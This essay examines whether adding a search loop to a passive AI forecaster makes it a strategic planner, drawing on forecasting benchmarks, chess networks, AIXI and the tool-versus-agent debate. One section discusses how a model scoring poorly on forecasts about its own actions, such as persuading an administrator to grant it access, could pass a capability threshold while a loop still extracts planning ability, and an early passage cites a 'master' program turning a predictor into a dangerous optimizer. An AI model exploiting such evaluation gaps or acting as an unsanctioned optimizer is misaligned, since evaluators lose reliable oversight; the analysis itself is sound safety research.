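# Does search over actions turn an event forecaster into a strategic planner?

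## The claim that search makes a forecaster into a planner

A forecaster is a person or system that states how likely events are, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A planner chooses an action for the results it expects. Search, which might connect the two, means going through possible actions, working out what each would lead to, and keeping the best.

Suppose a baker has a friend who predicts sales very accurately but never gives advice. The baker wants to sell all her bread on Saturday, so she asks how likely that is if she opens as usual (40%), opens an hour earlier (45%), puts a stall on the pavement (60%), or halves the price after noon (75%). She decides to halve the price. Together they have planned her Saturday, although the friend only made forecasts and the baker only listed options and compared four numbers.

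The claim is that adding one short program can turn any system that forecasts events well into a strategic planner. The system, like the friend, is a passive forecaster: it gives probabilities for events and neither acts nor chooses actions. The program, like the baker, is a search loop: it proposes actions, queries the forecaster about each, scores the answers and selects one. The part of the loop that generates candidate actions is the proposer. Each answer from the forecaster is an action-conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen given that a named actor takes a named action.

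That last definition is ambiguous, which is easier to see with some notation. Let Y stand for "the bakery sells out" and A for "the baker halves the price after noon".

- P(Y) is the chance that the bakery sells out, with nothing said about what the baker does.
- P(Y | A), the observational conditional, is how often the bakery sells out on the days when one sees the price halved.
- P(Y | do(A)), the interventional forecast, is how likely the bakery is to sell out if the baker halves the price by deliberate choice, whatever would normally have led her to do it.

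The second and third can be far apart, because bakers tend to halve prices on slow days.

### Five premises

The Saturday plan works because five things are true of the baker and her friend:

1. The forecaster accepts questions that name an action.
2. Its answers are about what would happen if somebody took the action, so they are interventional forecasts.
3. Somebody or something supplies candidates, and at least one of them is good.
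4. The answers are accurate enough to rank the candidates.
5. The queries are affordable, in money and in time.

An excellent forecaster can fail any of these premises. A drought model that turns sea temperatures into a probability may estimate P(Y) better than any other model but fail the first premise because it has no input for an action. The general definition of the task doesn't require one either. For event questions, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster as something that receives the information available before a certain date, plus a query that fixes the event, the deadline and the rule for deciding what happened, and returns a probability. An action is included only if someone writes it into the query. Language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) accept any sentence as a query, so they formally meet the first premise,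 regardless of how good their answers are.

Xu and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. A system that returns a number straight from a prompt has little, and one that makes many web searches and tool calls to produce its forecast has a lot. A system with a lot of this agency can still be a passive forecaster in the sense used here, because it chooses what to read but leaves others to decide what to do in the world.

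The fourth premise requires effect accuracy, meaning accuracy about the difference an action makes. It doesn't require high event-forecasting skill, meaning accuracy on questions about what will happen. If the baker's friend is ten points too high on every question, the four options stay in the same order and the baker chooses well. If the friend is off by only three points on average, but in random directions, he or she may well rank two options with true chances of 60% and 61% in the wrong order. The benefit of the choice is its decision value, meaning how much better the outcome of the chosen action is than that of doing nothing or of some baseline choice. In the bakery, it is 35 percentage points over opening as usual, provided the friend is right.

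Search is slow when each forecast takes minutes. In July 2026, Scott Alexander tried out a commercial AI forecaster for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking for the chance that people will catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three sub-programs and read 16 websites, and after five it returned 7%. At that pace, evaluating a hundred candidate actions one after another would take more than eight hours. A company choosing a product launch could wait that long, but the method would be too slow for anyone who has to answer an opponent within the hour.

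Because the claim covers any forecaster, one excellent forecaster that fails one premise is enough to refute it. The weaker claim that some forecasters become planners under search survives such a counterexample, and general-purpose language models are the natural candidates for it. Even then, if a brilliant strategist writes the list of candidate actions, the search loop may plan brilliantly with a mediocre forecaster, and most of the credit belongs to the strategist. The premises also assume that the goal is already specified. Whoever runs the loop has to define a good outcome, which is easy for a baker with bread to sell and much harder for most of what people want.

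### Tools, oracles and agents

The argument predates current language models. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was looking into the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, he suggested that a very capable machine might simply calculate the consequences of different actions and report them (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn answered that such a machine would be inherently unstable, because somebody could connect a "trivial 'master' program" to it and get a powerful optimizer. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the machine for the best data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

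Karnofsky then wrote out his machine in a few lines of code. The program takes a list of all possible actions, uses a prediction function to predict the outcome of each, scores each outcome by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. He wrote that only the prediction function would need to do anything beyond what humans and computers could already do. When Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise a goal, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted how well the program could carry out its plans, since one that can only send packets may get less done than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

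Those few lines of code assume nearly everything in dispute. The prediction function takes the hypothetical action as an input, which makes the first premise true by design and assumes the second. The list of actions is supplied in full, so nobody has to think of a good one. The program also runs through every possible action, as if queries took no time or compute. Tallinn is right that the rest is trivial given such a predictor and such a list, but the code is no evidence that a forecaster of elections and inflation rates is such a predictor.

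A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI one of his main objections to the institute. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then summarises the calculation for a human, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's tool is therefore already a planner, because it searches over actions and chooses one, even though it doesn't act on the choice. A passive forecaster doesn't make that first calculation, so it isn't a tool in his sense, and whether tools are safer than agents is a separate question from whether forecasters are nearly planners.

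In a reply to Karnofsky the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute pointed out that Google Maps uses methods that find a good route without checking every one. He compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, where finding the best sequence of moves is hard even though anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence will do. It took decades of mathematics and programming to show how to solve every position in at most 20 moves. He counted four parts of Karnofsky's machine that nobody had explained: how it grasps what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a plan without trying everything, and how it explains the plan to a human. Yudkowsky worried about such machines more than Karnofsky did, but his list gives one of the better reasons to doubt that a good predictor plus a short loop is enough to make a planner.

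In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. After reviewing methods of controlling it, they conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained that they treated the oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with a drive of its own. If he read them correctly, their oracle chooses its answers from the start, so the question of how a mere forecaster comes to make choices doesn't arise.

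The writer Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would not last, for two reasons. The first is competition. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so somebody will eventually remove the human. The second is that a system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run will end up better at prediction too. Gwern also expects any very intelligent tool to contain its own search processes and planners. These are predictions about what people will build and what training will produce, whereas the search-loop claim is about what can already be done with a given forecaster without retraining it.

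Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since an agent can decline to act and just answer. The point is fair, but the claim at issue requires the reverse, that a tool can match an agent.

### Three things an evaluator can score

AI developers and regulators increasingly use capability thresholds, which are test results at which a system requires extra safeguards. An evaluator worried about strategic planning can choose from at least three kinds of test. The evaluator can score the model's forecasts of world events, such as whether a central bank will cut rates by June. The evaluator can also score its forecasts about its own actions, such as whether an administrator will grant it access if it sends her a particular message. Or the evaluator can have the model produce plans and grade how they turn out.

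The middle option looks like a sensible way to save effort, but search threatens the inference behind it. Planning means foreseeing the results of one's actions, so a model that can't foresee the results of its own actions presumably can't plan. Suppose a model does badly on questions about itself, perhaps because its training data contained little about it or because it declines to answer them. Whoever builds the search loop can instead ask the model what happens if a contractor sends the message. If the answers are good, the loop can still plan, even though the model's poor answers about itself let it pass the safety test.

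If the five premises usually fail, though, the more serious mistake would be to set a threshold on ordinary event forecasting, which would put heavy safeguards on systems that cannot plan. The same uncertainty applies to proposals such as Scientist AI, which would limit powerful systems to explanation and prediction.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

This would matter little in practice if AI systems forecast badly, as they did until recently. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gives the example that a 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Lu gave twelve models news summaries and questions from the second half of 2024, taken from the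 forecasting site Metaculus. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135, still significantly worse than the experts Metaculus had paid to answer.

The longest-running comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute maintains. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, generated by a program from sources such as economic and conflict statistics. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

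In July 2026, sooner than the central estimate, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI led and was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. "Indistinguishable" means only that a test failed to detect a difference, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The human data are from 2024, when superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench, and the institute is extrapolating from them until a new round this autumn.

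In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) stated that humans still outperformed AI models and projected that AI systems might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is an open contest and doesn't compare AIs with Metaculus's professional forecasters under controlled conditions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, likens such wins to exhibition results.

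Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published before the July announcement, points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons and the dataset type. Good Judgment's brand is human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point holds, and it matters here because strategy happens over long horizons. The best AI forecasters on ForecastBench are also much better than the typical entry, which does poorly on market questions even though forecasters see the current market price. In *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, 442 of 527 entries do significantly worse than they would have done by copying that price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appear to beat it, and only on a test that doesn't correct for the number of entries.

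Nearly all of this evidence is about P(Y). Several companies now let customers ask what happens if a given condition holds, so the first premise is true of products on sale. The quality of the answers is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

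People already run the loop with an ordinary event forecaster when they bet. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, a trader can buy "yes", buy "no" or stay out, so the list of candidates is complete from the start. A small bet also has no noticeable influence on the event, so the trader needs only P(Y), and the second premise is easily met. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch bets wherever its system's forecast disagrees with the market, and that its portfolio, initially worth $100,000, has grown by 6% since June. A developer at a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though a return that high in the ranking probably owes something to luck. The baker can't use the traders' method, because halving the price changes the sales she is asking about.

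## How a search loop turns forecasts into choices

Suppose a citizens' group wants its state legislature to pass a clean-water bill. Its members think of four actions and ask a forecaster how likely the bill is to pass if they take each action on its own, and if they do nothing.

| Option | Forecast that the bill passes | True chance, if the forecast is within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 35–45% |
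| Publish a report on lead in the pipes | 41% | 36–46% |
| Bring residents to testify in committee | 44% | 39–49% |
| Run advertisements attacking the committee chair | 38% | 33–43% |
| Accept an amendment exempting farm wells, to win over the farmers' association | 47% | 42–52% |

The group accepts the amendment, because 47% is the highest number. A program could make the same choice in six steps:

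1. The proposer supplies K candidate actions. Here K is 4.
2. The program queries the forecaster about each action, and about doing nothing.
3. It turns each answer into a score that reflects what the group wants.
4. It selects the option with the highest score.
5. The group, or the program itself, carries out that option.
6. The program observes what happens, adds it to the information for the next queries, and starts again.

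The loop uses the forecaster only in the second step and the goal in the third. A saboteur in the group who wants the bill to fail could therefore use the same five forecasts to push for the attack advertisements, which have the lowest.

In this example the score is the forecast itself, but the third step can change the choice even when every forecast stays the same. If the group thinks the amended bill is weaker and worth only 80% of the original, the amendment scores 0.8 × 47 = 37.6. That is less than the 40 for doing nothing, and the testimony wins with 44.

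*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) defines planning as interacting with a simulator or a learned model of the world to inform the choice of actions. By that definition, the group is planning as soon as it runs the loop, even if the results are bad. The claim that search produces a strategic planner also requires the choices to be good.

### How wrong the choice can be

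There is a simple guarantee that makes the claim true in principle. Write p(a) for the true chance of success if the group takes action a, and q(a) for the forecast. Suppose every forecast is within e of the truth. Let b be the action that is really best, and c the action that the loop chooses because its forecast is the highest. Then

p(c) ≥ q(c) − e ≥ q(b) − e ≥ p(b) − 2e.

The first inequality holds because the forecast for c is at most e too high, the second because the loop chose c over b, so q(c) is at least as large as q(b), and the third because the forecast for b is at most e too low. The chosen action is therefore within 2e of the best action on the list. If the forecaster is never off by more than half a point, the group loses at most one point by trusting it, however long the list is.

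With e = 5 points, the bound is 10 points, which is more than the 9 points between the highest and lowest forecasts in the table, so it guarantees nothing here. The true chances could be 42% for the amendment, 43% for the advertisements, 45% for doing nothing, 46% for the report and 49% for the testimony. Every forecast would then be within 5 points of the truth, but the group would have picked the worst of its five options.

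The group needs an e below 1.5 points, half the difference between 47 and 44, to be sure that the amendment is the best option. It needs only an e below 3.5 points to be sure that the amendment is better than doing nothing.

The bound is pessimistic because errors that all the forecasts share cancel out, as they did for the baker's friend who was always ten points too high. If every forecast is between three and five points too high, the group loses at most two points, the width of that range. But the bound also requires a limit on e, the largest error on any action queried, and forecasters don't usually offer one. A Brier score averages over many questions, whereas search tends to pick the actions on which the forecaster is too optimistic. The guarantee also covers only the actions on the list, so if nobody thought of meeting the governor, even a perfect forecaster won't suggest it.

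### Looking more than one step ahead

The water group uses one-step choice, which means comparing the available actions, taking the best one, and then choosing again. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built a game-playing agent that works this way with a small language model. For each available action, the model predicts in words what the board will look like and what reward will follow. The same model, given a separate prompt, judges how promising a position is. The agent then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. It starts without the rules and writes its own rulebook after playing. Its success rate was 84% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 54% in Minesweeper, where a version with the true rules but no training reached 26%. The model was also trained on the results of its games, so its performance can't be attributed to look-ahead alone.

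One-step choice misses plans whose first step looks useless. Suppose the group can act once a month for six months and has the same five options each month, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible plans. The simplest way to search them, random sampling, is to draw 200 plans at random each month, run the forecaster on each plan as a whole, and carry out the first month of the best one. A set of 200 draws will miss every good plan 13% of the time if one plan in a hundred is good, and 98% of the time if one in ten thousand is.

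The cross-entropy method makes better use of the same number of queries. It draws 200 plans, keeps the 20 with the best forecasts, and counts how often each action appears in each month among those 20. It then draws another 200 plans according to these frequencies, and repeats this a few times. If most of the 20 plans it keeps start with testimony, later batches start with testimony more often. The method can narrow the search too early if the first 20 plans it keeps share a feature by luck.

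Both methods fix the whole plan in advance, whereas tree search lets later actions depend on what happens after earlier ones. Suppose the group could first take a private count of the committee's votes. The count changes nobody's mind, so one-step choice scores it at 40% and never picks it. But the count would show, with equal probability, either that the chair is undecided or that the members from farming districts are holding out. In the first case, testimony would give the bill a 56% chance and the amendment would give it 44%. In the second, testimony would give it 32% and the amendment 50%. The averages are 44% for testimony and 47% for the amendment, the same as in the table. A group that counts first can choose testimony in the first case and the amendment in the second, for an average of 53%.

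A tree search finds this by taking the maximum wherever the group chooses and the average wherever the world responds, a calculation called expectimax. It also requires the forecaster to predict the result of the count and then make further forecasts conditional on that result.

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, called rollouts, without growing the whole tree. It favours actions that did well in earlier rollouts or that it has rarely tried. MuZero, one of the agents that Chung and colleagues studied, combines this method with a learned model of its environment. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of Monte Carlo tree search with language models and gives 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents. It reports gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer, and only marginal gains on open-ended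 tasks without such a check. When the scores that guide the search are only weakly related to success, extra search can make the results worse.

Those findings come mostly from searches over steps of written reasoning, where each step leads to exactly one next state. A campaign for a water bill has no answer checker, and its next state depends on what a committee does. If anything, the survey's results overstate how well search works for strategy.

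### The ideal case

One can also ask what the loop would do with no limits on the forecaster or on the search. AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes, is the standard answer. For two steps, it chooses the first action a₁ that achieves

max[a₁] Σ[x₁] max[a₂] Σ[x₂] (r₁ + r₂) · P(x₁x₂ | a₁a₂).

Each x is what the agent perceives after an action, including a reward r. The formula covers every action and every possible perception, weights the total reward by its probability, and takes the maximum at each of the agent's choices. This extends the vote-count calculation to any number of steps.

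The probabilities come from a universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It weights every computer program that would have produced the observations so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Its errors soon become small on any sequence that a program could generate.

Even in AIXI, which combines a perfect forecaster with exhaustive search, search alone doesn't turn a forecaster into a planner, and someone first has to build a different forecaster. Solomonoff's predictor passively continues a sequence and has no place for an action. Hutter had to generalise it "to include action conditions" before the search could use it, so that each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns perceptions. He also had to add the reward as a separate part of what the agent perceives.

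The new predictor learns about an action when the agent takes it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves a finite limit on the predictor's total squared error over all time, whatever sequence of actions the agent takes. Its forecasts of the results of those actions must therefore eventually become accurate. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for actions the agent never tries, and a planner has to compare those actions with the familiar ones.

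No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly. Hutter's limited version considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. It takes time on the order of t · 2ˡ, so each extra bit doubles the time. Veness and colleagues replaced the universal predictor with a fast statistical one and the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search. The resulting agent learned to act sensibly on a range of small test problems. It can fairly be called a forecaster plus a search loop, although the forecaster took actions as input from the start.

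### A chess forecaster that plays

Chess is a clearer success. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the chance of winning after a given move. To play, a short program runs the network on every legal move, about 30 in an average position, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance, without looking further ahead. On the website Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit from later mistakes.

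So a network that only forecasts can play excellent chess when combined with a very simple loop. The network's training data matters just as much, though. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that itself works by search, estimate the winning chances after every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Each example was an action-conditional forecast, exactly the kind the loop uses. The examples included bad moves that no human would play, and Stockfish scored each move by its consequences, regardless of why a player might choose it. No comparable program exists to score the actions available in a legislature.

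A second network in the study comes closer to a passive forecaster. It receives only a position, not a move, and predicts the winning chances. In a comparison of small networks, it solved 77.5% of chess puzzles, against 83.3% for the network that receives moves, and the difference seems to come largely from the amount of training data. The loop can use this forecaster because the program can compute the exact position after any move from the rules of chess, so the forecaster only has to evaluate that position. In the water campaign, no rules give the state of the legislature after residents testify, so the forecaster has to predict that state as well as evaluate it.

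A network that chooses one move at a time can fail to finish a won game. When it is far ahead, several moves have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, and it can't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It may switch from one winning plan to another between moves, and sometimes end up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

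Deeper search helps when enough compute is available for it. In the same study's tournament, the value network of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, was rated 2418 without search. The full program, which also has a network for suggesting moves, was rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move. The rating of AlphaZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, rose from 1992 to 2470 in the same comparison.

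### What the queries cost

A language model forecasts much more slowly than a chess network. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a search loop in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. At each step, one model picks the K most promising actions from all those the page allows. A second model predicts the page each action would lead to, and the first model reads the predictions and chooses an action. The loop makes K + 2 model calls per step, or seven when K = 5, while an ordinary agent makes one.

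This loop uses the customer's goal twice, first when the model proposes actions and again when it chooses among them. To choose, the model reads five predicted pages and picks the best option without assigning numerical scores.

With look-ahead, the success rate of the language model GPT-4o rose from 19% to 26.5%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 14.5% to 25.5%. According to an appendix, the planner in these experiments was the larger Qwen3-32B, which may account for some of Qwen3-8B's gain. But Qwen3-32B solved only 16.5% of the tasks as an ordinary agent, so most of the gain probably comes from the loop. Most of the improvement also appeared with a more conventionally trained predictor. Huang and colleagues' improved predictor added only a further 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 for GPT-4o.

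GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, solved 39% of the tasks without look-ahead. Search improved weaker models, but replacing GPT-4o with a better model improved results more and used one call per step.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as it looks further ahead. With A possible actions and X possible observations at each step, a search m steps deep has (A × X)ᵐ branches. The water group has five options and three possible reactions each month, so a six-month plan has 15⁶, or 11,390,625, branches. If each evaluation took five minutes, as Scott Alexander's question about colds did, evaluating every branch once in sequence would take about 108 years. Fifty rollouts of six months each need only 300 queries, which would take 25 hours. The group could easily wait that long for a monthly decision, and it could run the queries in parallel. But fifty rollouts cover a tiny part of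 the tree, so the search is useful only if they reach the branches that matter.

At these prices, the fifth premise holds reasonably well for one-step choice, because almost anyone can afford a handful of queries per decision. Forecasts will probably get cheaper, but this would help only modestly with deep plans. If each query cost a fifteenth as much, the same budget would extend an exhaustive search only one month further into the future.

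### Why planners must be able to predict

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem does not prove the converse, so a good predictor may still be far from being a planner.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the probability of moving from one state to the next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent receives goals made up of several sub-goals, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm". A number n states how many sub-goals the agent can handle in a row. A second number, δ, states how far it may fall short: its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem then says that the agent's choices alone determine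 an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a true probability of 50% and the agent performs within 10% of the best, 51 sub-goals give a maximum error of about 10.5 percentage points. To reduce that to five points, the figure in the water-bill example, the agent would have to handle more than 220 sub-goals.

The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent choices between two goals when it can't reach both. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its move reveals which one that is. With enough of these choices, one can work out the transition probabilities, much as one can find out how likely someone thinks a horse is to win by offering them bets at different odds. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states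 and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. This is consistent with the fourth premise, that a one-step loop needs a correct ranking rather than correct probabilities.

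The first theorem still doesn't prove that a predictor plus a short program makes a planner. It shows that a general planner contains a predictor, and the reverse doesn't follow. Every good bridge player knows the rules of bridge, but most people who know them don't play well. The predictor in the theorem also covers the result of every action in every state, with an error limit on each, and skill at forecasting elections doesn't amount to that.

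Richens and colleagues say that one can use an accurate world model to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience. This is true given such a model and enough computing time, and the 2e bound leads to the same conclusion. But it assumes the model whose existence is in question. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and legislators keep some of their intentions private.

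The theorem does support the reverse inference that, within its assumptions, a system with no accurate model of what its actions do can't be a general long-range planner. Real agents are rarely good at everything, so the follow-up paper *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the general guarantee with one for each transition. An agent that reliably reaches the goals built around one transition must have an accurate model of that transition, even if it gets others wrong. But this knowledge is in the agent's choices and may not appear in its forecasts, so a model could answer questions about the effects of its actions badly and still act on much better information.

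## Where the candidate actions come from

The water group's search loop compared five options because the group's members had thought of four things to do. A search loop can only choose among the candidates it is given, so the third premise requires somebody or something to supply a good one.

This difficulty is easy to miss in chess, because the rules define every legal move. Politics and business have no such list. "Write to the governor" covers as many actions as there are possible letters one could send. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ sequences of 200 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a forecaster might well recognise that, but no loop can query the forecaster about them all. Something has to discard almost all of them before the queries begin.

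### How many tries it takes

Suppose the proposer draws candidates at random and each has a probability p of being a good plan. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one is good, known as coverage, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each sampled plan has a probability p = 0.001 of being good, 100 samples include a good plan 9.5% of the time and 3,000 samples include one 95% of the time. At five minutes per forecast, querying 3,000 candidates one after another takes more than ten days. A proposer with p = 0.1 needs only 29 samples to reach 95%, and querying them takes less than two and a half hours.

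The formula overestimates coverage for two reasons. It assumes independent draws, whereas a proposer may suggest a rally 3,000 times in different words. It also applies to one problem at a time, and p varies widely between problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, doubling the number of tries roughly squares the failure rate, so 10% becomes 1%, as the formula implies. Averaged over all the problems, the failure rate fell much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny p. For example, if p is 0.01 for half of a set of problems and 0.00001 for the other half, average coverage is 48% after 300 tries and only 51% after 3,000.

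*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia models solved none, possibly because their training data contained less code. More sampling can make up for a weak proposer, but perhaps not for one that lacks the relevant knowledge.

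A good candidate also helps only if the loop selects it. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harder mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. With standard methods for picking one answer per problem, such as taking the most common one, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In a search loop, the forecaster does the picking, so a good proposer doesn't make up for a forecaster that can't tell good plans from bad ones.

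### Lists and language models

The simplest proposer is a fixed list. The loop can find a good action only if the list contains one, and running the loop longer won't add one. A fixed list suits a trader on Kalshi or a committee choosing among five submitted bids.

When there are too many possible actions to list, a program can sample them at random, but most samples are useless. *SAGE* (2026), which plans robot movements, therefore uses one trained network to generate plausible movements and another to predict where each would lead.

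For tasks described in words, a language model usually proposes the candidate actions. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for one to eight distinct actions for a planner to consider. The web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) samples a model several times to get candidates, then uses a second model to simulate each action and a third to score the results. *SCOUT* (2026) has a language model suggest which objects a robot should move and in which direction, then adds more actions in case the model missed a useful one. All of these systems separate proposing actions from predicting their results. The predictor's specification in *EvoBelief* (2026) states that it "never proposes or selects" an action.

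In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how much proposing actions and choosing among them each contribute to a simulated robot arm's success. A model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements proposed eight movements at each step. A world model, which is a network that predicts the results of actions, then picked the movement that seemed to lead closest to a target. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect simulator achieved in its place, so better predictions could have added little. On tasks with new objects or motions, the proposing model almost never succeeded alone, and the world model couldn't help because none of the proposed movements were good.

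Without that proposer, the same world model succeeded 76% of the time by searching through sampled movements, but it had to score hundreds of them at every step instead of eight. Both results relied on nearby targets taken from expert demonstrations, and those targets already outlined the plan. Random sampling would also fail for a political campaign, which has far more possible actions than a robot arm has movements.

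### Asking what a winner did

One can get an action from a forecaster without a list of candidates by asking what an actor who succeeded probably did. The water group could give a language model the opening of a news story, "The clean-water bill passed last night after campaigners…", and let it continue. This uses P(A | Y), the probability of an action given success, in place of P(Y | A), the probability of success given an action.

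Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built game-playing agents on this idea. They used recorded play to train the kind of network found in language models. At each step, the record contains the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken, and the network learns to predict the action. To make the network play, a user enters a target for the total reward, and the network predicts a matching action. After each move, a program lowers the target by any reward received, and the network predicts the next action.

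In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a set of connected points, with a penalty of one for every step. When they asked it for the highest possible reward, it produced shortest paths. It did so without comparing the predicted results of different actions, so in this case a passive predictor came close to planning without a search loop.

The method works there because the maze involves no luck. Each step always leads to the same place, so whatever a successful walker did will work again. Suppose instead that a million people buy a lottery ticket and 100 of them win £50,000, while another 100 people open a bicycle repair shop and 50 of them make £50,000. Of the 150 people who made the money, 100 bought a ticket, so a forecaster asked what such a person did should give "bought a lottery ticket" a probability of two-thirds. That forecast is correct,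 but it is terrible advice, because a shop makes the money half the time and a ticket only once in 10,000 times.

The reason is Bayes' rule:

P(A | Y) = P(Y | A) × P(A) / P(Y).

The answer depends on both how well the action works, P(Y | A), and how many people try it, P(A). Somebody who picks actions with these probabilities would make the money about 17% of the time. That is far better than copying a random person but much worse than always opening the shop, which works 50% of the time.

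Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this in a game where one action always gives 1 point and a gamble sometimes gives 1 point but averages −2.5. In theory, a Decision Transformer asked for 1 point will choose the gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, no matter how much data it has. In their test it averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, where luck also matters, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games, and increasing its training data twentyfold didn't help.

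They prove that asking for an outcome works reliably only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing about how the chance events turned out. Their remedy is to group recorded games by what the player did, give every game in a group the group's average score, and ask for a high average. This won 81% of games of 2048. In the lottery example, ticket buyers would form a group with a very low average, so the advice would no longer be to buy one. But the remedy brings back the action-conditional forecast, because a search loop also relies on the average result of each kind of action.

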